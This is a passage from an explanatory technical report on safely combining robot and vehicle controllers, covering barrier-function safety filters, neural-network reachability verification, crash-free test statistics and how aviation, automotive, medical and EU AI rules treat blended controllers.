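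| Obstacle handling | Collisions per trial, shelf | Collisions per trial, moving obstacles | Joint jerk, shelf (rad/s³) | Joint jerk, moving obstacles (rad/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 13.4 | 48 | 46 |
| Penalty | 19.3 | 1.6 | 57 | 34 |
| BarrierIK | 16.8 | 2.1 | 66 | 54 |

The arm still collided 17 times per trial at the shelf. The test was designed to be hard, with a prescribed path that cut slightly into the frame, but a filter with a strict guarantee would have prevented every collision. This filter's guarantee is only approximate because it moves the joints in steps, and its solver uses linear approximations and satisfies the condition only up to a numerical tolerance.

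At the shelf, BarrierIK did better than the penalty by a margin just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. With moving obstacles, the penalty did slightly better, but that difference could easily be due to chance. BarrierIK may have lost an advantage there because it does not use the obstacles' velocities. Guler and colleagues report that its contacts were shorter and shallower than the penalty's in both tasks.

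In a study with ten people, BarrierIK's safety filter reduced collisions compared with the other two solvers when the planner was helping. But people had the fewest collisions when they used BarrierIK without the planner, so blending itself did not make the task safer. Participants tended to prefer either no assistance or the planner with BarrierIK, although the differences in workload ratings were not statistically significant.

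### When no command satisfies every condition

A filter with several barrier functions may permit no command at all. Suppose a robot stands between two walls that approach it from the left and the right at 1 m/s each. Both are 0.5 m away, α is 1 per second, and u is the robot's velocity to the right. The barrier function for the left wall requires u ≥ 0.5 m/s, and the one for the right wall requires u ≤ −0.5 m/s. The robot could easily satisfy either constraint alone, but no command satisfies both.

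Molnar and Ames give an exact test for whether a permitted command exists when commands have no limits. They multiply each barrier condition by a non-negative number, chosen so that the command cancels when the conditions are added. A permitted command exists if and only if the remaining sum is non-negative for every such choice of numbers. For the two walls, adding u − 0.5 ≥ 0 and −u − 0.5 ≥ 0 gives −1 ≥ 0, which is false, so no command is permitted.

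They also show how to combine several barrier functions into one, so that the filter has a single condition and a closed form. If the machine has to satisfy all of them, the combined function is the smooth minimum

h = −(1/κ)·ln(Σ e^(−κhᵢ)).

The soft minimum h = −(1/κ) ln Σᵢ exp(−κhᵢ) is never above the smallest hᵢ, so the set where h ≥ 0 lies inside the intersection of the original sets. With N functions, h is at most ln(N)/κ below the smallest hᵢ. For example, if two margins are both 0.2 m and κ is 10, h is about 0.13 m.

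This proves that the combined set is safe, but not that the machine can stay in it. For the robot between the walls, the two margins have equal weight in the smooth minimum, so the command cancels out and h falls at 1 m/s whatever the robot does. The single condition has no solution either. Molnar and Ames therefore call the result a candidate barrier function, which becomes a barrier function only if a further condition holds.

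The method can also express alternatives, which a list of simultaneous conditions cannot. To avoid a rectangular obstacle, a robot has to be to the left of it, to the right, above or below, so Molnar and Ames use a smooth maximum of four functions. A smooth maximum overestimates the true maximum and would count a strip of the obstacle at a corner as safe, so they subtract a buffer. In one simulation they combined 12 functions for three obstacles, and the robot reached its goal without a collision. A larger κ makes the combined set more accurate, but in the limit the command jumps at the corners.

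### Actuators that are too weak

The closed form assumes unlimited commands. The filter with B's certificate commands up to 2.6 m/s² of braking to keep the cart off the wall. If the brakes can deliver only 2 m/s², the cart hits the wall at about 0.05 m/s. Full braking from the moment the filter intervened would have stopped the cart 9 mm short of the wall, but the filter eases off too early because its certificate assumes stronger brakes.

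Rabiee and Hoagg (2023), in *Composition of Control Barrier Functions With Differing Relative Degrees for Safety*, build limits on the command into the barrier by treating the actual command as an extra state variable, which follows an internal command that has no limits. A limit such as "brake by at most 2 m/s²" can then be written as a barrier function and combined with those for obstacles using a smooth minimum. In simulation, a wheeled robot with limits on its speed, acceleration and turning rate reached four goals past six obstacles.

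The theorem states that both the safety constraints and the command limits hold at all times, assuming that the internal command can influence the combined function everywhere on the boundary of its set. This assumption needs to be checked. For example, a cart is 20 m from a wall, moving towards it at 10 m/s and braking at 1.5 m/s², and its brakes can reach 2 m/s². With all rates set to 1 per second, this state is well inside the combined set. But the cart needs 25 m to stop even at full braking, so it will crash. The assumption fails at boundary states where avoiding the wall requires more braking, staying within the brake limit requires less, and the two effects cancel.

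*A Closed-Form Control for Safety Under Input Constraints* (Rabiee and Hoagg, 2024), a later version, computes the command with a formula instead of numerical optimisation. It also explains that a small κ makes the filter overcautious, while a large κ makes the combined function steep where two margins are nearly equal. With the 13 functions of the 2023 simulation and κ = 10, the combined margin can be up to 0.26 below the smallest individual margin.

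The backup method described above doesn't need the assumption about the boundary, because it counts a state as safe only after simulating an escape within the limits. For the cart at 20 m, it would simulate full braking, find that the cart hits the wall, and exclude the state.

### Errors in the state estimate and the model

A safety filter can fail when its information is wrong. If the sensor of the cart with α = 0.5 overestimates the distance to the wall by 30 cm, the filter still allows 0.15 m/s when the cart touches the wall. A slope that adds 0.1 m/s towards the wall also causes a crash, because the filter does not account for it. However, if the wheels turn 20% faster than commanded, the cart never reaches the wall, because its approach speed is still proportional to the distance.

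An engineer can allow for the worst case by subtracting the largest sensor error from h and the largest drift from the permitted speed. At a measured distance of 2 m, this lowers the speed limit from 1.0 to 0.75 m/s. In *Safe Input Regulation for Robotic Systems*, Singletary (2022) writes that real-world uses of barrier functions are less common partly because they need a very accurate model, and develops filters that need less knowledge of the dynamics.

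### Stopping short of the goal

Filtering, like blending, can leave a robot stuck. Suppose the goal lies behind the middle of a long, straight wall, and the combined controller always commands the robot to drive straight toward the goal. Near the wall, the filter removes the part of the command that points into the wall and keeps the part parallel to it. The robot then moves along the wall to the point opposite the goal, where it stops because the whole command points into the wall.

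The filter cannot choose a way around the wall, because it uses only the present state and makes the smallest safe change to the combined controller's command. A planner or gate before the filter has to choose the route.

### Ensembles of learned filters

When the only information comes from cameras, engineers may have no model from which to derive a barrier function. They can train a network to act as the filter, but Tabbara and Sibai (2024) write in *Learning Ensembles of Vision-based Safety Control Filters* that formally verifying such a network is not currently feasible. They therefore tested whether several learned filters together make fewer mistakes than one.

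The experiments used simulated driving scenes with 57,000 labelled frames from six cameras. An action counted as unsafe if it occurred in the five frames before a collision, and as safe otherwise. The best ensemble took a majority vote of 30 filters, built from three training methods and two pretrained image models. It classified 77% of the safe actions and 81% of the unsafe ones correctly. Averaging the outputs of the same 30 filters with equal weights recognised 90% of the safe actions but only 54% of the unsafe ones, partly because the other filters' outputs can outweigh one filter's strong warning.

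On average, each filter alone recognised about 69% of the unsafe actions. If the filters had made their mistakes independently, a majority vote of 30 would have caught more than 99%. The vote actually caught 81%, which means that many filters miss the same unsafe actions. This is plausible for networks trained on the same data.

These figures measure accuracy on recorded frames, and no theorem derives a safety guarantee from them. The best ensemble accepts about one unsafe action in five. The tests also don't show what would happen if the filter were steering, since its corrections would lead the car to states that are not in the recordings. A majority vote is awkward to use as a filter because it does not reduce to a single linear condition on the command. Tabbara and Sibai suggest using only the conditions of the filters that voted against the proposed action.

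### When to filter and when to keep the original certificates

Filtering is the better choice when the components have no certificates, as with most learned controllers, or when their certificates conflict. It also saves work when the components change often, because a retrained network needs no new proof if the filter stays the same. The filter needs only one barrier function, as long as it covers the machine's whole range of operation.

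Keeping the components' certificates is better when no such function is available. For example, two controllers may be certified on different regions, and a filter built for one region would confine the machine to it. Keeping the certificates is also better if the onboard computer cannot run a model and solve for a command at every step, though the added computation can be small. BarrierIK ran at 98 updates per second in a test capped at 100.

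How much the filter reduces performance depends on how often it intervenes. In the cart example, at best it delayed the cart by 0.08 seconds compared with B alone, and at worst it removed everything B contributed. BarrierIK made the joints move less smoothly, which can matter in delicate work.

Engineers can also place the filter after components that all satisfy its barrier condition. The blend of those components then satisfies the condition too, so the filter should never have to act. Any correction indicates a fault, such as a component using an outdated state estimate or a network that no longer meets its certificate.

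## Verifying and testing the combined controller as a new one

If a combined controller inherits no certificate and has no safety filter behind it, engineers have to prove or test its safety as they would for a new controller. A proof can cover every state in a region, but so far proofs work only for small networks. Engineers can test controllers of any size, but the tests bound the failure rate only under the tested conditions.

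### Following a whole set of states

Reachability analysis follows a set of states through time instead of a single trajectory. Each computed set must contain every state the machine could be in, and it may contain others. For a controller that issues commands in steps, the procedure is:

1. Choose a starting set, usually a box with a range for each state variable.
2. Enclose the network's output, which means computing limits that contain every command the network could give in that box.
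3. Put these limits and the largest disturbance into the model of the machine, to get a set that contains every possible next state.
4. Check whether this set lies inside the safe set. If it does, repeat from step 2 with the new set. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive, because the excess may come from the enclosure. Split the box into smaller pieces and try again.

Ten successful rounds prove safety for ten steps. If the set of next states lies inside the starting set, a single round proves safety for all time, because the starting set is then invariant.

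The tanh controller u = −2·tanh(x) shows how a crude enclosure can fail. Suppose the plant's next state is 1.1x + 0.1u and the safe set is again −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, so u lies between −1.523 and 1.523. Adding the ranges of the two terms gives a next state of up to 1.1 + 0.152 = 1.252, which is outside the safe set. But this sum combines x = 1 with the command for x = −1, which the controller never gives at x = 1. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early tools for neural controllers often had large over-approximation errors.

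Linear bounds avoid this error because they bound the command as a function of the state. In the safe set, tanh(x) differs from 0.762x by at most 0.082. The next state is therefore within 0.017 of 0.948x, so its magnitude is at most 0.965 and the safe set is invariant. Splitting the safe set into 20 pieces of width 0.1 also works, since even the crude method then gives at most 0.957. However, 20 pieces per variable make 160,000 boxes for four state variables and about 4 × 10¹⁵ for twelve.

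Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* how the verifier α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with splitting. It bounds each nonlinear unit above and below by a line. For example, a ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), so if z is between −1 and 3, the output is at most ¾(z + 1) and at least zero. Working backwards from the output, the verifier combines these lines into one linear bound for the whole network. The minimum of this bound over a box is easy to compute. The verifier then splits the boxes where the bound is inconclusive, and can process tens of thousands of them at once on a graphics processor.

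The same verifier can check a certificate directly. To prove that the region where a function V is below ρ is invariant, it checks every state in a surrounding box. Wherever V is below ρ, the next state must still be in the box and have a lower V. This avoids the build-up of enclosure errors over many steps, but someone has to supply V first.

### Why a gate makes the enclosure harder

For a blend w₁u₁ + w₂u₂, a verifier has to bound the outputs of the gate and both experts, as well as the products of weights and commands. With the experts u₁ = −2x and u₂ = −6x on the same plant, the next state is 0.9x under the first and 0.5x under the second, so the safe set is invariant under any convex blend. But if the verifier only constrains each weight to lie between 0 and 1, it has to allow for both being zero. The next state is then 1.1x, and the proof fails. Writing the blend as u₂ + w₁(u₁ − u₂)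 fixes this because it forces the weights to add up to one.

The product in this formula still causes errors. Li and colleagues enclose products with McCormick bounds, which are planes above and below the product. Even the tightest such bounds can be off by a quarter of the product of the widths of the two factors' ranges. If the weight can be anywhere between 0 and 1 within a box, and the difference between the experts' commands varies by 4 units, the error can be as large as 1 unit. Splitting helps only when the boxes are so small that the weight hardly changes within them. A gate that goes from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.01 needs boxes much narrower than 0.01.

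The Lipschitz constant expresses this difficulty as a number. It is the smallest L for which a change of size d in the state never changes the command by more than L·d. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) derives a bound for mixtures of classifiers in which the gate's constant adds to those of the experts. For two controllers with convex weights, a similar calculation gives

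L of the blend ≤ L of the steeper expert + (L of the gate) × (largest disagreement between the experts).

If both experts have a constant of 5 and disagree by up to 4, and the gate has a constant of 10, the bound is 5 + 10 × 4 = 45, so the blend can be nine times as steep as either expert.

A gate that selects one expert avoids the products but creates branches. If a set of states crosses the border between two experts, the verifier has to follow both, which can produce 1,024 sequences in ten steps with only two experts. *CertMoE* (2026), a method for language models, first certifies which experts the gate can select for a perturbed input and then certifies the sub-network made of those experts. A verifier for controllers could likewise drop the experts that the gate cannot select in a given box.

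Limiting where switches can occur also reduces the number of branches. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) verifies the stability of a pendulum whose friction can switch between two levels only within two narrow ranges of angle. The proof uses a separate learned Lyapunov function for each level. This case is easy because friction removes energy at both levels.

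### Cocktail

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Cocktail*, got around the gate by replacing the whole mixture with a single network before verifying it.

The method first trains a weighting network by reinforcement learning. At every step, the network reads the state and gives each expert a weight between −A and A, where A is at least 1. The weights need not add up to one. The system then limits the weighted sum to the permitted range of commands. The training reward heavily penalises leaving the safe region and otherwise favours small commands, which use less energy.

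These weights allow a much wider range of commands than switching or blending. If two experts command 1 and 3, switching can produce only 1 or 3, and a convex blend can produce only values from 1 to 3. With weights between −2 and 2, the mixture can produce any command from −8 to 8. This helps when both experts are wrong in the same direction, but a certificate shared by the experts no longer guarantees that the mixture is safe.

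Wang and colleagues argue that the best mixture must do at least as well as any single expert or switching rule, because the weights can reproduce both. They cite a theorem that their learning algorithm converges to the global optimum. Even if it does, that optimum is for expected reward, which combines safety with energy use, so reaching it does not prove that the mixture is safe.

In the second stage, distillation, Wang and colleagues trained a student network to reproduce the mixture's commands, with two additions to keep its Lipschitz constant small. In some randomly chosen training steps, they shifted the state in a direction that increased the student's error, but still trained the student to output the command for the original state. They also penalised large network parameters. They calculated the Lipschitz constant by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can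 stretch its input, which actually gives an upper bound. For comparison, they distilled another student without the two additions.

They tested the controllers on three simulated systems, with two experts and 500 random starting states for each. The table shows the percentage of those states from which the system stayed safe.

| Controller | Oscillator | Three-variable system | Cart with a pole |
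|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 85% | 91% | 81.6% |
| Expert 2 | 79.4% | 88.6% | 84% |
| Switching between the experts | 88.4% | 96.8% | 90.4% |
| Mixture | 98% | 98.2% | 99% |
| Student, plain distillation | 98.4% | 97.6% | 99% |
| Student with a small Lipschitz constant | 98.8% | 99% | 98.6% |

On the oscillator, the mixture failed from 10 starts and switching failed from 58, a difference too large to be due to chance. The results for the mixture and the two students are too close to rank them.

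No controller reached 100% on the oscillator because some starts are bound to fail. Both state variables start between −2 and 2 and have to stay there. In the first step, the first variable changes by 0.05 times the second, whatever the command. From (1.95, 1.5), for example, it rises to 2.025, so the run fails immediately. Such starts make up 1.25% of the region, or about six in 500 if the starts were drawn uniformly, and the student with the small constant failed from six.

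### What Wang and colleagues proved

To verify a student, Wang and colleagues approximated it with piecewise polynomials, treated the approximation error as an extra disturbance, and computed an invariant set of the oscillator under this approximation. The computation took about 32 minutes for the student with the small Lipschitz constant and about 11 hours for the plainly distilled one, whose invariant set was also more conservative. They could not verify the mixture with the tools of the time.

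The two students' constants were 7.6 and 20.5. At the same accuracy, a constant 2.7 times as large needs pieces 2.7 times as narrow, so about seven times as many pieces are needed in two dimensions. The time differed by a factor of 20, probably in part because the plain student also needed more complicated polynomials.

The 98.8% is a test result, so it does not guarantee that any untested starting state is safe. The invariant set covers fewer starting states, but the oscillator is proven to stay safe forever from each of them under every disturbance within the assumed limit. Wang and colleagues also simulated 1,500 runs from inside the set, and all were safe, consistent with the proof.

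Their proof for the three-variable system is much narrower. It covers 15 steps, or 0.75 seconds, from a box that fills one four-millionth of the starting region. For the plain student, the software hit a memory fault after 12 steps. They report no proof for the cart with a pole.

None of these proofs covers errors in the measured state. Wang and colleagues found that case too hard to verify, so they tested it in simulation. They perturbed the oscillator's measured state by 10–15% of its range, choosing the perturbations to cause as much harm as possible. The student with the small constant stayed safe from 98.8% of starting states, compared with 95.2% for the plain student.

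A proof about a student controller does not apply to the mixture it imitates, so the machine has to run the student. Retraining the student, for instance to add a third expert, requires verifying it again.

### Mixtures of decision trees

In *MoËT*, Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019) instead built mixtures simple enough to verify directly. They used decision trees as the experts, each choosing an action through a series of yes-or-no comparisons, and trained the trees and the gate to imitate a neural controller.

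The gate scores each expert with a linear function of the state, then turns the scores into weights with the softmax formula e^(scoreᵢ)/Σ e^(scoreⱼ). Exponentials are hard for Z3, the solver used for verification, which determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The verified version therefore runs only the expert with the largest weight. That expert always has the largest score, so the gate can compare the linear functions directly, without exponentials.

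In a test by Vasic and colleagues, a controller had to keep a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. They used Z3 to search for a starting state from which the pole would tilt too far. For every mixture they checked, Z3 proved that no such state exists. Checking took 5.5 to 11.7 seconds with two experts and up to 336 seconds with eight. The number of experts affected the time more than the depth of the trees did.

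The proof covers only ten steps of a task that lasts 200, and it uses a linear approximation of the cart's motion. The problem was also very easy. In the best mixtures, one expert always pushes left and the other always pushes right, so the gate alone decides the direction by comparing a weighted sum of the four state variables with a threshold. Vasic and colleagues did not verify the version of their model that averages the trees.

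### What the tools of 2025 and 2026 can handle

An annual competition shows what current tools can verify when a neural controller runs in a feedback loop with the machine it controls. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results, from four tools and 12 benchmark problems. The controllers have at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers, 12 inputs and six outputs. Some tools can analyse larger networks in isolation, but in a feedback loop the enclosure errors may grow with every step.

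The quadrotor benchmark is near the upper limit. It has 12 state variables and a controller with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. The tools have to prove that the quadrotor reaches a target height and holds it within five seconds. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, which builds on α,β-CROWN, took 58 minutes and split the starting set into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach succeeded only when the starting ranges were a hundredth as wide.

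Small systems can also be hard to verify. A cart with a pole has four state variables, but its controller acts 50 times a second for ten seconds. CORA was the only tool to verify it, and the result covers 2.6% of the original starting set because each variable's starting range was shrunk to 40% of its original width. A spacecraft-docking problem with a nonlinear speed limit remains unsolved.

Only one benchmark, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, combines several networks. It has nine, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons. The system's previous instruction to the pilot determines which network runs next. CORA and JuliaReach do not support this kind of switching, so their developers wrote special programs for it. CROWN-Reach checks at each step that only one instruction is possible, so it never has to follow two branches.

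These checks took less than half a second each, partly because they allowed only one pilot response to each instruction. If the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, the aircraft avoids a near-collision at two of the four initial descent rates in the benchmark, and the tools found violations at the other two. With the worst permitted acceleration, the aircraft is safe at only one of the four.

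No benchmark includes a gate that blends its experts' outputs. α,β-CROWN supports multiplication and softmax, so an engineer could enter a gate and its experts as one formula. But Li and colleagues give no such example, and it is unclear how large a blended mixture the tools can verify.

Progress has been slow. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same 12 benchmarks, and Sasaki and colleagues report that the tools solved essentially the same ones in 2026 as in 2025. The main change was speed. For example, JuliaReach's time for a double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

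Training a controller for verification helps much more. In one benchmark with two networks of the same size that steer a robot around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify the one with standard training and 2.3 seconds for the one trained on sets of states rather than single points. This agrees with what Wang and colleagues found for their student networks. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) goes further and trains a controller using only bounds on its reachable sets, without a separate reward for the task. It notes that verification usually comes after training, when it is too late to help an unsafe controller.

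### What crash-free runs show

If a controller is too large to verify, engineers have to rely on tests. Suppose a combined controller crashes with an unknown probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The probability of n runs without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100 runs, this equals 5% if

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295.

ABNet completed 100 simulated runs without a crash, so engineers can state with 95% confidence only that its crash rate is at most about 3%. A controller with a higher crash rate would complete 100 runs without a crash less than 5% of the time.

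After n crash-free runs, the bound is roughly 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p and ln 0.05 is close to −3. Bounding the crash rate at one in a million runs would take about three million crash-free runs. A single crash in 100 runs raises the bound from 3% to 4.7%. The 1,500 safe runs from inside the oscillator's invariant set would alone give a bound of 0.2%, which the proof reduces to zero as long as the model holds.

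The bound holds only for the tested conditions and only if the runs are independent. A hundred runs from nearly the same start past the same obstacle may provide little more evidence than one.

If engineers adjust the gate after a crash, they have a new controller and need new runs to test it. Repeating the old scenarios shows only whether the adjustment fixed the known failures. If they test several combinations and keep the best, they need to correct for that selection, for example with a PAC-Bayes bound. Tests of the components do not count towards the bound.

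### Tests aimed at combinations

Random tests can easily miss the situations where combining controllers is dangerous. If one run in 1,000 involves a risky handover, 100 random runs will miss it about 90% of the time. Engineers can use what they know about the components to choose better starting states.

The blend is most likely to be unsafe where the components disagree. For two components with weights w and 1 − w, the distance from the blended command to the nearer of the two original commands is

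min(w, 1 − w)·|u₁ − u₂|.

Engineers can compute this for many recorded or simulated states and start test runs where it is largest. For the robot in front of the round obstacle, the two commands are 3 m apart and an equal blend is 1.5 m from each, so this method finds the collision immediately. The method does not work for merged parameters, as the two mirrored tanh networks showed. Engineers can instead compare the merged network's command with the blend of the original commands.

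Tests should also cover the states where the gate changes fastest. Multiplying the weight's rate of change by the disagreement between the controllers shows how much of the command's change comes from the gate. The runs should cross each border in both directions, since switching from cart controller A to B is always safe but switching back may not be. They must also include repeated crossings, because only a test with the gate running would have exposed the crossings that drove the state out of the disc. Logging the weights while adding sensor noise near the border shows whether the gate starts to switch rapidly.

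A third group of tests starts from states where only one component is certified. Suppose the cart is 1 m from the wall and approaching it at 3 m/s. Controller B would keep it from hitting the wall, but under controller A it would crash after half a second. A run from this state shows how much weight the gate gives to A. In every test, engineers can also log each time the gate gives weight to a component while the state is outside that component's certified set. These events are near misses even if nothing goes wrong, and they may be frequent enough to reveal a bad gate long before the first crash.

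Software can also search for failures. Before trying to prove a condition, α,β-CROWN uses gradient descent to look for a state that violates the condition. For a combined controller, such a search could start from the states where the controllers disagree most and minimise the smallest safety margin during the run. The corners of the starting region are also worth testing. In the competition, the tools found that one double-pendulum controller fails when all four state variables start at their maximum. Random starts rarely come close to such a corner, since only one in 10,000 has all four variables in the top tenth of their ranges.

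Aimed tests over-represent difficult states, so their crash rate is not the overall crash rate. Engineers can correct for this if they know how often those states occur in use. Suppose 0.1% of runs involve a handover. If 300 handover tests produce no crashes, the crash rate in such runs is at most 1%, with 95% confidence, which adds at most 0.001 percentage points to the overall rate. If 3,000 tests of other runs also produce no crashes, the rate there is at most 0.1%, again with 95% confidence. The overall crash rate is then at most about 0.101%, with at least 90% confidence because each bound may be wrong up to 5% of the time.

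## What regulators and standards ask when approved controllers are combined

In aviation, road vehicles and medicine, the approval of two controllers does not extend to their combination, which is a new or at least a changed function and needs its own evidence. Few rules mention combined controllers, so engineers have to work out most of the consequences from general provisions on reuse and change. European guidance on machine learning in aviation excludes mixing weights that keep adapting in service, while the US rules for medical devices can allow them within limits the regulator has authorised in advance.

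### Controllers that stop learning before release

The US civil aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), distinguishes in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) between learned AI, which stays the same in operation, and learning AI, which keeps changing. The manufacturer of a learned system may record flight data and retrain the system offline, but each new version needs safety assurance. With learning AI, nobody can assess every version, so the assurance has to cover the learning process. The FAA treats this as a research topic, and in 2024 it expected the work to stay at an early stage for more than three years. It also suggested that learning AI may need new regulations, such as recurrent certification.

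The roadmap is a plan, not a regulation, and it has no rule for combining two accepted systems. Existing regulations require the designer to show that a system performs its intended function and that its failures are adequately mitigated. For a blend, that system is the one that produces the final command, so evidence about each component alone is not enough.

The distinction between learned and learning AI applies to the rule that computes the mixing weights, not to the weights. A gate can change the weights many times a second and still count as learned if its parameters are fixed. Gain scheduling works this way. The algorithm of Gohari and colleagues would count as learning AI because it learns from rewards and costs during operation. Adaptive mixing control is harder to classify because its formula for the weights is fixed but uses an estimate that the controller updates in flight. The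 FAA asks whether an algorithm is under the designer's direct control or adapts in operation, and both descriptions fit adaptive mixing control. The FAA encourages companies to raise such questions early, and settles criteria for individual projects in documents called issue papers.

### What EASA asks when an approved model is reused

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper covers only models that are frozen at approval, which excludes a gate that keeps learning in flight. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, which *Cocktail* uses to train its weighting network. EASA initially accepts no supervised-learning components at the two highest assurance levels, which correspond to catastrophic and hazardous failures, so a learned gate whose failure could crash an airliner would not qualify.

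EASA's unit of assessment can contain several models and the conventional software around them. Two networks and their gate could form one such unit, and the applicant would have to verify the requirements for the whole unit, including by evaluating its performance for every pair of parameters that define its operating conditions. Evaluating parameters in pairs can miss failures that require more than two unusual conditions at once, such as the double-pendulum controller's failure.

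Before reusing a trained model, the applicant should check whether its intended behaviour, operating conditions and performance fit the new use. This check resembles the record of properties and assumptions that engineers need before combining controllers, but it is less specific, so it could miss a conflict like the one between cart controllers A and B.

EASA lists four kinds of change to a previously approved model:

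- use in a new place, such as another airport
- use for a new function
- new development tools
- new hardware to run it on

The list of changes does not include combining two models. Even if only the hardware changes, the applicant has to verify the unit's requirements again, so combining models is unlikely to require less. The closest listed change is a new function, for which nearly all the objectives on data, training and implementation apply again.

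Nearly all of these objectives also apply again after fine-tuning. The guidance on reuse does not mention averaging the parameters of several models, but nobody has verified the merged network's parameters either, so the same reason for demanding new evidence applies.

Issue 02 is guidance, not yet binding law. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. In June 2026, it released a proposed Issue 03 for comment. According to EASA (2026), Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning and operations without a person present. A paper by EASA (2026) for a September conference still describes both texts as proposals and lists change management among the evidence that authorities may need.

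### A trusted monitor around a changing controller

The standards organisation ASTM International takes a different approach in F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which it wrote mainly for drones. The standard describes how a trusted monitor can switch from an untrusted controller to a recovery controller, as in the Simplex scheme. The current edition lets engineers upgrade the untrusted controller after certification with minimal change to the approval. One appendix covers a neural network that adapts in flight, so mixing weights may keep adapting inside the untrusted part. The monitor's limits may also vary, but only in a way determined during design.

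The assurance effort moves to the monitor and the recovery controller. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* (2021) that these parts need the same assurance level as the function they protect. Every operating point needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery controller that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the designer must close the gap or prohibit operation.

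An upgrade can create such a gap by making one of the monitor's assumptions false. For the cart that approached a wall at 3 m/s, the fallback had to take over 2.87 m from the wall, assuming the motor could accelerate the cart at no more than 2 m/s² between checks. If a software update raises that limit to 3 m/s² and the brakes stay the same, the fallback has to take over at 3.04 m, so the old threshold is 17 cm too close to the wall.

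ASTM F3269 also allows several monitored systems in one aircraft only if they do not compete to supply the same output. This rules out giving two controllers separate monitors and then averaging their commands in a gate. The engineers would have to treat both controllers and the gate as one untrusted function, with a single monitor behind it.

In its roadmap, the FAA still had open questions about this approach, including why the backup should not be the main controller if it can guarantee safety. For combined controllers, the usual answer is that the backup is too slow or too cautious for normal operation.

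### Road vehicles

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, lets manufacturers reuse a qualified software component, but the qualification applies to a specified use. A component that controlled the brakes directly has a different use once a gate mixes its command with another controller's. The standard has no separate rule for blends, but its change management rules require an impact analysis before such a change, and the integrated software needs to be verified again.

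If the mixing weights are fixed numbers that engineers set after building the software, they are calibration data. ISO 26262 requires manufacturers to specify the valid values of safety-related calibration data and how those values depend on each other. A manufacturer can therefore verify a range of weights before release, which makes later changes within that range much easier to justify.

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, but blending controllers can be dangerous even when nothing malfunctions. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, their average may steer into the obstacle, although both controllers and the averaging software work as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from such shortcomings in the intended function. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI, including safety arguments, data, testing and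 monitoring after release. It sets no numerical limit on how far mixing weights may move before the safety argument needs revision.

Nvidia's DRIVE AV software, which Mercedes-Benz uses in its CLA model, runs a learned driving system and a conventional one side by side. It switches between them rather than blending their outputs. In a January 2026 keynote, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained that a component called the policy and safety evaluator lets the learned system drive when it rates that system as reliable enough for the situation, and otherwise the conventional system takes over.

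Huang did not give the evaluator's thresholds, but the handover is safe only if the rating drops early enough. For example, a car travelling at 30 m/s that can brake at 6 m/s² needs 75 m to stop, so braking alone cannot prevent a collision if the rating drops only 60 m before a stationary obstacle.

### Medical devices

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device generally needs a new review for changes that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan is an exception. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer may then make the changes it describes without a new submission. The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI-enabled software, reissued in August 2025, asks for three parts:

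- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, including their combined effect

The modifications may be automatic and may differ between patients or hospitals. Mixing weights could therefore adapt during use if the plan specifies how and each update meets acceptance criteria set in advance. A plan that only gave open-ended permission to learn would not be specific enough.

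The guidance has no special rule for combining two authorised controllers. Each plan applies to one device, so having a plan for each of two insulin controllers does not permit a manufacturer to blend them. The manufacturer would normally have to submit the blended device for review and could include a new plan for changing its weights.

With insulin, for example, the protocol would have to test that both controllers receive the dose the pump actually delivered. Suppose one controller proposes 4 units and the other proposes none, so an equal blend delivers 2. Insulin keeps working for hours, and controllers often subtract insulin that is still active from the next dose. If each controller records its own proposal instead of the delivered dose, the first overestimates the active insulin by 2 units and the second underestimates it by 2. The second may then propose too much at the next step.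 Tests of each controller alone would not reveal this mistake.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk AI system undergoes a substantial modification. This is a change to the system that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial.

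The Act does not mention blending. A company that combines two assessed AI systems into a new product would have to assess the whole product, because neither original assessment covered the gate that combines them. The company can later change the weights without another assessment if it included those changes from the start.

The Act as adopted in 2024 applies the rule on repeating the assessment to high-risk medical devices, but leaves cars and aircraft mainly to their own legislation. In aviation, EASA based its proposed specifications on the section of the Act that contains the technical requirements, which does not include that rule.

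The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027, and those for the separate list of high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 August 2028 and 2 December 2027 respectively, at the latest. Manufacturers should check the amended text before planning a release around either date.

### One blend, retuned after release

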